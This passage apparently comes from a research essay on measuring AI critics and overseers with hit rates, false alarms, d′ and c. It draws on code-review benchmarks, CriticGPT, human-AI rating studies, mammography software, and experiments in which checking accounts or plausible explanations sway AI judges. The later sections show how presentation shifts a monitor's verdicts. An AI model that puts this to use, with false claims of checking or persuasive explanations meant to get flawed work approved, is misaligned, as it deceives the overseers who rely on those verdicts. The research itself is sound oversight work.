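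That ranking depends on M, which is hard to define. With 100 places, the corrected rates are 37 and 29 percent, and the first critic again has the higher rate. M is the number of lines if a hit requires only the right line. But if a hit also requires the right explanation, the critic must choose among all the faults each line could have, so a lucky hit is much less likely. The correction therefore matters most in studies that score only location.

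Real critics don't place their claims at random. A critic that always complains about boundary conditions will often hit planted off-by-one errors without recognizing them, so k/M underestimates its chance of a lucky hit. A critic that makes several claims about the same line covers fewer places, so k/M overestimates that chance. The formula also assumes that a critic either recognizes the error or has no idea where it is, but many will have a vague suspicion.

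Matched pairs give a more realistic estimate of how often a critic finds the error by luck. Researchers can run the critic on the clean version of each program and count how often one of its claims identifies the place where the error would have been. If that happens 12 percent of the time, 0.12 can replace k/M in the formula. This rate accounts for the critic's habits, such as often flagging boundary conditions, and researchers don't have to choose M.

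In Litvak's peer-review benchmark, the best system caught 71 of 100 planted errors with about 51 comments per paper. Under the rough model, randomly placed comments would catch that many only if each paper had about 72 places where an error could occur. Most papers have several hundred sentences, so chance can't explain most of the catches, although the comments may still include many false ones.

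### Comparing critics at equal length

Researchers can also limit how much each critic says. The hit rate at k, or recall at k, is the share of items for which at least one of a critic's top k claims matches the known error. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* uses it with a k of 5. The reviewers had to rank their findings by severity, and nobody told them that every code change contained a bug. The catch rate on open-source projects rose from 47.7 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9 percent with Claude Opus 5, released five months later. Since only the top five comments counted, the newer model can't have raised its rate by adding more comments beyond the fifth.

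The same limit makes changes to a prompt easier to interpret. Instructions that encouraged a reviewer to explore the project raised its catch rate by up to 5.8 points and its cost by 10 percent. Without the limit, that gain might have come from a longer list of complaints. False alarms may still have risen under the limit.

Zhang and Abernethy allowed models to list up to five problems per withdrawn paper, and some models listed far fewer than others. The table gives the results for papers supplied as PDFs.

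| Checker | Problems reported per paper | Hit rate at 5 | Average share of problems judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 4.8 | 48.2% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 4.7 | 38.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.8 | 38.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.3 | 39.2% | 35.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.6 | 11.0% | 36.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had about the same hit rate as o4-mini while making 30 percent fewer claims. Claude's hit rate was low partly because it reported few problems per paper. When the researchers supplied most of the papers as LaTeX source code instead, Claude reported 3.4 problems per paper and its hit rate rose to 24.1 percent. The new format may also have helped it understand the papers, so the extra claims may not account for all of the increase.

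One remedy is to cut every list to the length of the shortest. If one critic made ten claims and another made four, researchers can compare the top four from each. This works only if the claims are ranked, because a critic that lists problems in page order would lose everything it found near the end. If the researchers have no ranking and keep four of the ten claims at random, a critic with a single correct claim has a 40 percent chance of keeping it.

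Severity is an imperfect substitute for confidence, because a critic can be sure of a small mistake and unsure about a serious one. In Song's study of reviews by different models, the outside reviewers labelled 70.0 percent of their matched complaints and 54.7 percent of their unmatched ones major or critical. Dropping the less severe complaints would remove some false claims along with many correct ones.

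Average precision, in its usual sense from information retrieval, uses the whole ranking. It is calculated by taking the precision of the list down to each planted error that the critic found, adding these values, and dividing by the total number of planted errors. If a program has two errors and the critic describes them in its first and fourth claims, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2, or 0.75. If they come third and fifth, it is (1/3 + 2/5)/2, or 0.37. False claims after the last hit don't affect the score, so a critic can end with a long list of doubtful claims without penalty and may gain if one of them is right. Zhang and Abernethy use the same name for a simpler quantity, the average share of a paper's reported problems that the judges considered true. A reader who compares "average precision" between studies needs to check which definition each study used.

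### Equal numbers of reviews

Some studies match the number of reviews instead of the number of claims. This matters when researchers combine reviews, because a weak reviewer with several attempts can find more defects than a stronger one with a single attempt. In GUITAR-Bench, Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.3-Flash four times. One run found 24.7 percent of the planted defects on average, and the four runs combined found 45.3 percent. Opus 5.5, with the same control program, found 42.1 percent in one run.

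Song asked whether a second review is more useful when it comes from a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the 30 Korean-language items, which contained 150 planted errors. In 900 sessions under ten conditions, Song compared Claude's own reviews with those of GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the other models scored significantly higher on F1 than Claude did in a fresh session.

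When Song combined two reviews, one by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 matched 56.7 percent of the errors, against 42.7 percent for two by Claude. The 95 percent interval for the 14-point gain runs from 6.7 to 22.0 points. The gain may come from using different models, or from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the 29 items with no failed session, two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 52.4 percent of the errors and the mixed pair matched 56.6 percent. The interval for that difference runs from −2.1 to 10.3 points, so the experiment doesn't show whether mixing models helps more than using the stronger one twice.

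The pairs of reviews also differed in how many claims they made. Song's average precision and recall imply that Claude made about four claims per review and GPT-5.4 about seven. The mixed pair made roughly eleven claims, compared with about nine for two Claude reviews and fourteen for two GPT-5.4 reviews. Claim count could explain part of the mixed pair's lead over two Claude reviews, but not why it did at least as well as two GPT-5.4 reviews, which made more claims. These are rough estimates because they come from averages over many sessions.

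Song also warns that the comparison matches the number of calls but not the computing power used. One review may involve far more reasoning than another, and only the Gemini sessions recorded how much text the model processed.

### Repeated readings of the same code

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how hits and false alarms both rise when an auditor reads the same code repeatedly. The study used short Python functions written by an AI, all of which passed the tests the AI had seen. The 110 functions that failed a second, hidden set of tests counted as defective, and 150 that passed it counted as correct. An AI auditor, gpt-5.6-terra, read each function eight times. A function counted as flagged if, in any of the readings considered, the auditor reported a problem serious enough to block it.

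The auditor flagged 10.7 percent of the defective functions with one reading and 30.0 percent with eight, and the eighth reading still added about two points. The share of correct functions flagged also rose, to 16.0 percent, so the higher hit rate alone does not show that repetition nearly tripled the auditor's ability. Dong reports that the auditor gained 1.68 points of recall for each extra point of false positives over the eight readings, which implies that a single reading flagged about 4.5 percent of the correct functions.

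| Readings | Defective functions flagged | Correct functions flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10.7% | 4.5% | 0.45 | 1.47 |
| Eight | 30.0% | 16.0% | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Twenty, pooled across three auditors | 48.2% | 36.0% | 0.31 | 0.20 |

The auditor's d′ barely changed between one reading and eight, while c fell by half. Flagging a function if the auditor objects to it in any reading is a more lenient rule than relying on one reading, and its effect was almost exactly that of a looser criterion. Pooling three auditors raised recall further but lowered d′. With only 110 defective functions, small differences in d′ are uncertain, but there is no sign in these data that repeated reading made the auditor better at separating defective functions from correct ones.

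The auditor also objected to many of the same functions across readings. If the readings had been independent, each with the same chance of flagging any defective function, eight readings together would have flagged about 60 percent of the defective functions.

The low d′ partly reflects gaps in the specifications. The first three auditors did not flag 57 of the defective functions in any reading. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of these, the written specification didn't determine the result that the hidden tests expected. No auditor could reliably find such defects from the specification, so the study probably understates how well the auditor would recognize clearer mistakes.

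Changing the instructions also raised both rates. When Dong added one sentence telling the auditor to look for what the visible tests didn't cover, recall rose by 30.9 points and the rate of flags on correct functions rose by 20.7 points.

### When a longer critique reflects more skill

All these controls can be unfair to a critic that writes more because it has found more errors. Suppose a document contains ten errors. One critic makes six claims and another makes three, and each claim correctly identifies a different error. If researchers keep only three claims from each critic, the two tie, although the first found twice as many errors.

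Regression on claim count has the same weakness. Researchers might fit the model

$$\log\frac{P(\text{catch})}{1-P(\text{catch})} = \text{critic} + \beta \times \text{claims} + \text{difficulty of the item}$$

and treat the critic term as skill at equal length. But skill is one of the things that determines the number of claims, so holding that number constant removes some of the skill the study set out to measure. The regression must also allow for the size of the item. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* reports that reviewers were less likely to catch bugs in larger code changes. If larger changes also attract more claims, leaving out size would make extra claims look less useful than they are.

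A longer list of reports also doesn't always include more of the real errors. In GUITAR-Bench, the best agent made 237 reports and had higher recall than another agent running the same model, which made 383. The argument about skill also applies to the CriticGPT contractors. A contractor who stopped after two comments may have been in a hurry or may have seen nothing else wrong, and we can't tell which from the critiques alone.

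Checking the extra claims on the longer list is a better test. If they are correct about as often as the claims on the shorter list, the longer list probably reflects more discoveries. If they are rarely correct, it is mostly padding. In Zhang and Abernethy's study, o3 made roughly 370 more claims than Gemini 2.5 Pro across the 245 papers. Both judges accepted 350 of o3's claims and 293 of Gemini's. The difference of 57 implies that about 16 percent of o3's extra claims were correct, less than half the rate for Gemini's claims overall. This calculation treats o3's list as Gemini's list with more claims added, which is only approximately true. The result suggests that o3 found more real problems but its additional claims were much less reliable.

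Matched pairs also help test whether a critic writes more because it finds more. If so, it should write less about the clean version of a program than about the version with a planted error. If its critiques contain six claims either way, their length is weak evidence of what it found.

The most informative comparison tests each critic at several length limits and plots errors caught against false claims, as McAleese and colleagues did with the length bonus. If one critic catches more errors at every level of false claims, researchers don't need to decide which length is fair. A study that can test only one length should choose the length that the critic's users would actually read.

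### Raising precision by deleting claims

Shortening a critique can raise its precision and lower its recall. Suppose a document has five planted errors and a critic makes ten claims, ranked by confidence. Four are right: the first, second, fifth and ninth. The critic has a precision of 40 percent and a recall of 80 percent. Keeping only the top two claims raises precision to 100 percent and lowers recall to 40 percent. F1 rises slightly, from 0.53 to 0.57, even though the critic now reports half as many of the errors. The gain in precision comes entirely from the critic's existing ranking, since deleting claims at random would leave precision at 40 percent on average.

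A critic can also protect its precision by reporting nothing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported no problem in 64.9 percent of the papers that Zhang and Abernethy supplied as PDFs. Precision is undefined for an empty list, so the researchers left those papers out of the average. Claude therefore had the highest precision of the five models, 36.4 percent, and by far the lowest hit rate, 11.0 percent. Similarly, in Song's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash with access to the original request had the highest precision of the ten conditions (35.1 percent) and the lowest recall (20.0 percent).

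Discarding a critic's less serious complaints can remove most of the evidence that it can tell good work from bad. In Dong's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported at least one problem of any severity in 59.1 percent of the defective functions and 34.0 percent of the correct ones, for a d′ of 0.64. When only blocking problems counted, it flagged 4 of the 110 defective functions and 5 of the 150 correct ones, so d′ was close to zero. It looks much worse than gpt-5.6-terra when only blocking problems count, but slightly better when all problems do. Some of the discarded complaints may have had nothing to do with the hidden defect, since a complaint did not have to match the defect to count.

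Removing false claims is still worthwhile if the method can recognize them. Researchers can test a filter by comparing it with cutting the critic's ranked list to the same length. In the example with ten claims, keeping the top five leaves three correct ones, so precision and recall are both 60 percent. A filter that also keeps five claims improves on the critic's ranking only if more than three of them are correct. If it keeps all four correct claims, precision is 80 percent and recall is the same as for the full list.

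Better evidence can produce that kind of improvement. Trębacz and colleagues found that when GPT-5 could read the whole project and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change.

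## Whether critique assistance sharpens raters or only makes them object more

A rater who reviews work with a critic's help may catch more errors for two reasons. The critic may point out errors the rater would have missed, which raises d′. Or a list of complaints may make all work look worse, so the rater objects more readily to everything.

Suppose the company gives Rater B a critic, and B then catches 80 of the 100 flawed programs, up from 60. The critic may have made B better at telling flawed programs from clean ones, or only more likely to object. To tell which, we need to compare how many of the 100 clean programs B flags with and without the critic.

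| | Flawed programs flagged | Clean programs flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 60 | 10 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| With critic, if only sensitivity changes | 80 | 3 | 2.71 | 0.51 |
| With critic, if both change | 80 | 10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| With critic, if only the criterion changes | 80 | 24 | 1.53 | −0.07 |

If B flags more than 24 clean programs, the critic has made B worse at telling flawed programs from clean ones, even though the catch rate is 20 points higher. (Chen and colleagues set up a similar contrast for model overseers, which the next section covers.)

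To tell sharper judgment from more frequent objection, a study needs raters with and without a critic's help to judge both flawed and clean items. The critic must review the clean items too, because if only flawed items came with a critique, raters could learn that a critique means a flaw. It is also better for each rater to judge an item only once, with or without help, because a second look may improve the verdict by itself.

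The alternative is a forced-choice test. B's expected share of correct picks would stay at 86 percent, the figure given by the area theorem, if only the criterion loosened, but would rise to 97 percent if d′ were 2.71.

A rater who copies a good critic's verdicts will have the critic's d′, so even a real rise in d′ doesn't prove that the rater is judging better. A study should also report the critic's own hit and false-alarm rates.

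### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of critique assistance at OpenAI, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. People read a summary of one aspect of a story or article and wrote as many criticisms of it as they could. Those with help also saw up to eight critiques from a model, sorted by the model's estimate of their usefulness. They could copy a critique into the form and edit it.

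Each question had three summaries: one by the model, one written honestly by a person, and one in which the same person had deliberately included a hard-to-spot flaw. That person described the flaw, then checked whether other people had found it and judged whether each of the other criticisms was valid.

| Deliberately flawed summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw found | 27% | 45% |
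| Share of criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary (derived) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The last row follows from the two above it. With help, people made 0.96 valid criticisms per summary, and 71 percent of their criticisms were valid, so they made 0.96/0.71, or 1.35, in total, of which 0.39 were invalid. The same calculation gives 0.23 invalid criticisms without help. People with help therefore made about 55 percent more valid criticisms and about 70 percent more invalid ones, although the samples are too small to show that invalid criticisms increased more.

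There is some evidence that critique assistance sharpened raters. Assisted raters made about 0.50 more criticisms per summary, of which 0.34, or 68 percent, were valid. Raters who had only become more willing to object would normally add criticisms that were clearly worse than the original ones, but these were nearly as good.

Every summary in the table had a flaw, so the study gives no false-alarm rate. Complaints about flawed work are more likely to be right, and the same people might have accepted many bad critiques of a sound summary. Saunders and colleagues planted the flaws because they worried that people were accepting invalid critiques. This let them confirm that the extra criticisms included real catches, but they could not measure how often a misleading critique turned people against a good summary.

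The results for the model's own summaries are just as ambiguous. People criticised 54 percent of them without help and 78 percent with it, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Raters could have produced these numbers either by getting better at spotting flaws or by being more easily persuaded that there were some.

The button for using model critiques may also have affected the results, because clicking is much less work than writing, and people edited only 15.3 percent of the model critiques they used. Some unaided raters may have noticed a fault but not bothered to describe it. They would then appear to have a stricter criterion in the scoring, whatever they thought of the summary.

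The experiment nearly had the controls needed to measure false alarms. The honest and deliberately flawed summaries answered the same question and came from the same person, so they were nearly matched pairs. If independent checkers had identified which honest summaries had no flaws, the false-alarm rate would have been the share of those that people criticised, and it could have been compared with and without help.

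### Contractors who worked with CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues gave some contractors a review form that already contained CriticGPT's critique. The contractors mostly kept or deleted its comments, and less often reworded them or added their own.

Contractors with CriticGPT's help wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems than CriticGPT's own, but more than those of unaided contractors. Assisted contractors therefore made more real catches and more false claims, which is what a looser criterion for reporting problems would produce.

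The assisted contractors did better than the model-only trade-off curve from the previous section, so their editing improved on what the model could achieve by changing the length of its critiques. Deleting wrong comments takes some discrimination. But showing that the model sharpened the contractors would require the contractors' own curve. Contractors told to write longer reviews without AI might also have covered more of the serious problems and invented more problems that weren't there. Nobody tested this, and the false-alarm rate on clean code is also unknown because every program in the comparison had a known bug.

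It is also unclear how much the people added overall. On bugs that contractors had found in real ChatGPT answers, raters preferred the assisted critiques to unaided ones 60.4 percent of the time, and CriticGPT's own critiques to unaided ones 62.8 percent of the time. The difference is within the margin of error.

#### The "flawless" answers

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on a large subset of ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers.

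The 24 percent covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, while the 6 percent covers "flawless" answers in general, so we can't conclude from these figures that the critique made contractors four times as likely to notice a problem. Suppose an unaided second contractor would rate 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers poorly. If CriticGPT objected to 200 of the 1,000, including 48 of those 60, contractors who reviewed the 200 would rate 24 percent poorly even without reading the critiques.

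In that case CriticGPT would still be useful for flagging which answers the company should check again, but it wouldn't have helped anyone check them. The contractors may also have accepted some false claims, since the 24 percent rests on their judgment after seeing the critique. A fairer comparison would give the same 200 answers to contractors with and without the critiques, and mix in some answers in which CriticGPT flagged no problems.

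#### A forced-choice test

In their forced-choice test, McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions to a difficult programming-competition problem, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed and couldn't run the code. Some also saw a model's critique of each solution.

The critiques produced a small gain that could easily have been chance. Contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, so a better critic had plenty of room to improve it.

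The researchers suspect that the critic was too weak for the task. They had sampled many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, but sampled only one critique per solution, from an early critic without the search procedure. A critique that missed the bug would be little help to the contractor, and a critic that finds fault with both solutions gives the contractor no reason to prefer either.

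This result shows that a critic can produce plausible objections without helping people decide which program works, but it doesn't show that the gains on easier code came only from a looser criterion. Models are now far better at code than in 2024, so the test is well worth repeating with a current critic.

### Developers with AI help

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of Python and Java projects containing deliberately inserted problems. Some began with a review by ChatGPT, and the paper reports a significant increase only in the number of low-severity issues they found.

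That could mean ChatGPT drew attention to small faults, or that developers became more willing to mention them. The number of serious issues found may also have risen by too little to detect in 72 reviews.

False alarms are easier to count when developers write tests instead of comments, because a test that fails on a correct program is a false alarm. A test failure on a defective program counts as a hit. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025), researchers ran each participant's tests on one correct version of a program and 37 versions with a planted defect.

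| | With a language model | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 48 |
| Found at least one defect | 29 (97%) | 41 (85%) |
| Had at least one false alarm | 27 (90%) | 32 (67%) |

More of the people with a model found something, and more of them raised a false alarm. More tests could explain both increases. The comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment because the participants without a model came from an earlier study. The table counts people instead of verdicts, so it can't be used to calculate a meaningful d′.

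### Verdicts and evidence

Help can give the rater a verdict ("this is wrong") or material to check. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared the two with 290 people and calculated both d′ and c. Participants saw 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present. The puzzles included misleading words that seemed to fit. Participants did ten rounds with feedback and ten without.

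One group had no help. Three groups got an AI recommendation that was right 70 percent of the time. One of these got the recommendation alone, one got it with an explanation, and one got it with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group got the evidence and the tools but no recommendation.

| Help | Change in c, compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
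| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence and tools, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

All three kinds of recommendation made people more willing to say that a theme was present, but the type of help had no significant overall effect on d′. The shifts are large enough to mislead anyone who counts only hits. Benk and Miller put the baseline c at 1.16, which is very cautious. If a person's d′ stayed at 1.5, lowering c from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise hits from 34 to 47 percent and false alarms from 3 to 6 percent.

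People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their criterion was no different, so a company can't assume that experienced reviewers are immune to this effect. Over time, the people who got a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their criterion further. The group without recommendations took longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation. Its d′ also improved most between the two halves of the experiment.

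This result is limited as evidence about error detection because a hit in this experiment meant recognising a theme, not finding a mistake. If an AI assistant mostly tells reviewers that work is fine, the same effect might make them approve work more readily and so catch fewer mistakes. Each person's d′ is also a rough estimate, with only ten rounds per half, so a modest change in sensitivity could have gone unnoticed.

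*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of help on a task closer to error detection. Google DeepMind asked raters to check whether sentences from its Gemini models were factually accurate. One group worked alone, and nine others each saw a different selection from an AI fact-checker's output. The main analysis covered 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was low. Its verdicts on these were right only about 60 percent of the time, and people did better.

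Accuracy improved significantly only when raters saw the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters with this help were correct 79.3 percent of the time, against 71.3 percent for raters alone. When the verdict was wrong, they were correct 64.0 percent of the time, against 61.5 percent alone, so the help did no detectable harm.

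Raters who also saw the AI's verdict and reasoning were correct up to 86 percent of the time when the AI was right. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing raters an argument for each verdict neither helped nor harmed them.

These results suggest that evidence can sharpen raters, while verdicts mostly lead them to agree with the AI. They don't quite prove it, because Jain and colleagues divided the sentences by whether the AI was right, not by whether the sentence was accurate. If raters had been too forgiving, becoming stricter would also have raised their accuracy. The researchers have a correct label for every sentence, so they could calculate d′ and c for each kind of help.

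The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided raters judged 82.7 percent of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1 percent in the first round. Evidence no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A study with beginners may therefore overstate how much a critic will help a company's regular reviewers.

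### Whether raters can reject false claims

How far a critic raises d′ depends partly on how well the rater separates its true claims from its false ones. Say that Rater B makes all the objections B would have made alone, plus some that come from the critic. If the critic catches a share g of the bugs that B misses, and B accepts a share t of those true claims, the new hit rate is

$$H_{\text{assisted}} = H + (1-H)\,g\,t.$$

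If the critic makes a false claim about a share q of the clean programs that B would have approved, and B accepts a share f of those, the new false-alarm rate is

$$F_{\text{assisted}} = F + (1-F)\,q\,f.$$

Let g be 0.5, t be 0.9 and q be 0.3. B's hit rate rises from 60 to 78 percent whatever happens on clean programs. If B accepts 20 percent of the false claims, the false-alarm rate rises from 10 to 15 percent and d′ rises from 1.53 to 1.79. If B accepts 60 percent of them, the false-alarm rate rises to 26 percent and d′ falls to 1.41. If B accepts about 45 percent, d′ does not change.

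*EduPanel* gives some idea of how well experts reject an AI's mistakes. The 12 experts first scored each teaching video by themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, including the 26 planted errors, and rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5. If a 1 or 2 counts as an objection, they objected to 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct scores.

These rates give a d′ of 1.13 and a c of 0.72, so the experts could tell wrong scores from right ones to some extent but were reluctant to object. The full range of agreement ratings gives an AUC of 0.77, close to the 0.79 that this d′ predicts. The experts caught larger errors more often, objecting to 29 percent of scores that were off by two points and 55 percent of those off by four.

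Scores that were too harsh are the most relevant errors for anyone using a critic, because they resemble false claims about sound work. The experts objected to only 40 percent of them, compared with 51 percent of scores that were too generous. If failing to object meant accepting the claim, the experts would do worse than break even in the example.

The experts mostly kept their own ratings. They changed 21 percent of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17 percent where it was correct. Of the changed ratings on planted errors, 17 percent moved towards the planted score and away from the right one. The low rate of revision isn't necessarily a failure, because keeping one's own rating is a good response to a wrong suggestion. Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's probably protected the experts, and the contractors who started from CriticGPT's pre-filled critiques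 didn't have that protection.

The same reluctance to revise limits how much experts gain from good advice. On scores that the researchers hadn't altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. No group rated the videos a second time without AI, so some of the gain may come from practice. The person who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. The gain shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points when the reference scores are based only on the experts' blind ratings.

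The experts agreed with each other more after seeing the AI's scores, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when everyone has read the same advice. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a tiny test in which four people read the same AI critique of a paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8, and nobody knows which set of ratings was more accurate.

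### Computer-aided mammography

Since the late 1990s, radiologists have worked with software that marks suspicious areas, and the data on false alarms are much better for this software than for critics. In mammography, a hit means calling back a woman who has cancer, and a false alarm means calling back a woman who doesn't. The table gives rates from two comparisons of the older software and one recent trial of AI, along with d′ and c calculated from those rates.

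| | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 radiologists, no software | 32.2% | 16.9% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Same radiologists, with software | 42.1% | 23.9% | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Seven US facilities, before software | 80.4% | 9.8% | 2.15 | 0.22 |
| Same facilities, with software | 84.0% | 12.8% | 2.13 | 0.07 |
| Swedish trial, two radiologists | 73.8% | 1.5% | 2.81 | 0.77 |
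| Swedish trial, AI-supported | 80.5% | 1.5% | 3.03 | 0.66 |

The first pair of rows comes from *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, in which 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that had originally passed as normal, including 31 from women who developed cancer before their next screening. With the software, 17 of the 19 flagged more of the cancers, and all 19 called back more women. But d′ hardly changed, so the changes are almost exactly what a looser criterion would produce.

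The same thing happened in ordinary practice at seven American facilities that adopted the software between 1998 and 2002. False alarms rose by a statistically significant amount, and biopsies increased by about 20 percent. The rise in cancers flagged was not statistically significant, since only 156 of the women screened with the software had cancer. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms stayed nearly the same.

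The software may even have lowered sensitivity. Across 43 facilities, the AUC was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it, after adjusting for differences between patients and radiologists. The comparisons were not randomised, so something else about the facilities could explain part of the gap. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found a much smaller rise in false alarms, from 8.1 to 8.6 percent, but no rise in the share of cancers caught.

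For every mark the software placed on a cancer, radiologists saw nearly 2,000 false marks. In the formulas above, q was so high that even radiologists who dismissed nearly all the false marks would call back more healthy women.

The Swedish trial, reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, had a better result. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening detected a significantly higher share of cancers with the same rate of false alarms, which a looser criterion alone can't explain.

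However, the trial compared two ways of running a screening programme, not the same radiologist with and without help. The AI marked suspicious areas and also gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Even if radiologists saw no more in each image than before, they could catch more cancers without raising more false alarms overall by becoming readier to call back women with high scores and more reluctant to call back women with low ones.

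## How the presentation of the work shifts the rater's criterion

The way work is presented can change a rater's scores, just as a critic can. AI models often accompany an answer with an explanation or an account of how they checked it. This added text may make a fault harder to see, which lowers the rater's sensitivity. It may also change how readily the rater objects without making the fault any less visible, which shifts the criterion.

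Suppose every program arrives with a note saying that the AI has tested all boundary cases, and Rater B's catches fall from 60 to 40. If B also flags only about 4 of the 100 clean programs, down from 10, d′ is still 1.53 and the note has only made B more trusting. The company could hide the note or ask B to be stricter. If B still flags 10 clean programs, d′ has fallen to 1.03. Asking B to be stricter would then bring more false alarms, and B needs more time, better tests or more evidence instead. (In this second case c rises from 0.51 to 0.77, although B treats clean programs exactly as before, because the curve for flawed programs has moved and taken the midpoint with it.)

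### Accounts of checking that lead to more rejections

Chen and colleagues designed their restaurant study to test whether a detailed account of checking makes AI overseers gullible. The study used 19 tasks, each with a correct and a flawed recommendation. The five models also saw excerpts from customer reviews, which always included the one that revealed the violation.

The account given with the recommendation had four levels. The first was no account, and the second was a four-step summary. The third was a list of the user's requirements, each declared satisfied. The fourth added a claim that one particular requirement had been re-examined, and this claim was false whenever the recommendation was flawed. In half of the trials, each excerpt also had a label naming the restaurant it described. The study ran every combination three times and produced 4,551 usable judgments. The table shows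 Chen and colleagues' results for the trials without labels.

| Account | Errors caught | Correct work rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 0.80 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 99% | 50% | 0.75 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 0.70 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with extra claim | 100% | 60% | 0.70 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The researchers attribute the whole loss of accuracy to the criterion. That is probably right, but the d′ values are weak evidence for it because the hit rate was close to 100 percent. Harder errors would give a better test. Each row is based on about 285 verdicts on flawed recommendations, and the models missed about four errors with no account and none with a detailed one. If they had missed four in both cases, d′ would have fallen from 2.42 to 1.90, and much of the change would have looked like a loss of sensitivity.

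The effect differed greatly between models.

| Model | Correct work rejected, no labels | Correct work rejected, with labels |
|---|---|---|
| qwen3-next-80b | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| minimax-m2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| gemma-3-27b | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

The arrows run from no account to the most elaborate one. Two Claude Opus models changed much less, from 22 to 30 percent and from 26 to 37 percent without labels, and showed no significant trend. Both come from the same developer, and the five models differ in many ways, so the study can't show what makes a model resistant.

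Labels helped every model because many rejections came from a fault in the display. Without labels, models complained in about 60 percent of false alarms that they couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described. With labels this complaint disappeared, but total false alarms fell by only 42 percent, from 592 to 342. Rejections because no review positively confirmed a requirement rose from roughly 65 to 165, so some models seem to have rejected the same kind of work for a different reason.

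Filtering by confidence wouldn't have solved the problem either. When qwen3-next-80b wrongly rejected a recommendation, its average confidence was 94.4 out of 100, compared with 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. A filter might help with Gemma, whose confidence was nearly 16 points lower on its false alarms.

If a developer used these overseers' verdicts as a reward, a correct answer would be approved 61 percent of the time without an account of the model's checking, but only 40 percent of the time with a detailed one. Training would teach the model to leave out the account, whether or not people found it useful. The reward would also be a weaker measure of correctness, since a detailed account shrinks the gap in approval between correct and flawed answers from about 60 points to 40. Removing the account before the overseer sees the answer would avoid both problems, and Chen and colleagues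 suggest doing this for susceptible models.

The study covers one kind of task, in which the decisive evidence is always visible, and no people judged the same items. It doesn't show what happens when an account helps hide an error.

### Explanations that lead to more approvals

A similar experiment with images found a shift in the opposite direction. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. They kept the image and the answer the same but changed the explanation.

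Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4 percent of wrong answers and 23.3 percent of correct ones. With a plain explanation written to support the answer, they rejected 29.7 percent of wrong answers and 12.6 percent of correct ones. Accuracy fell by less than two points, because the additional correct answers they accepted largely offset the additional wrong ones. The average d′ did not clearly change, but c rose by 0.39. (Cai and colleagues treat acceptance as the signal, so they report this as a fall of 0.39.) AI recommendations also shifted the criterion of Benk and Miller's volunteers without clearly changing their sensitivity.

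Deliberate persuasion had no more effect than a plain explanation. Arguments generated with 41 persuasion techniques lowered the rejection of wrong answers by an average of 12.5 points, compared with 12.7 for the plain explanation.

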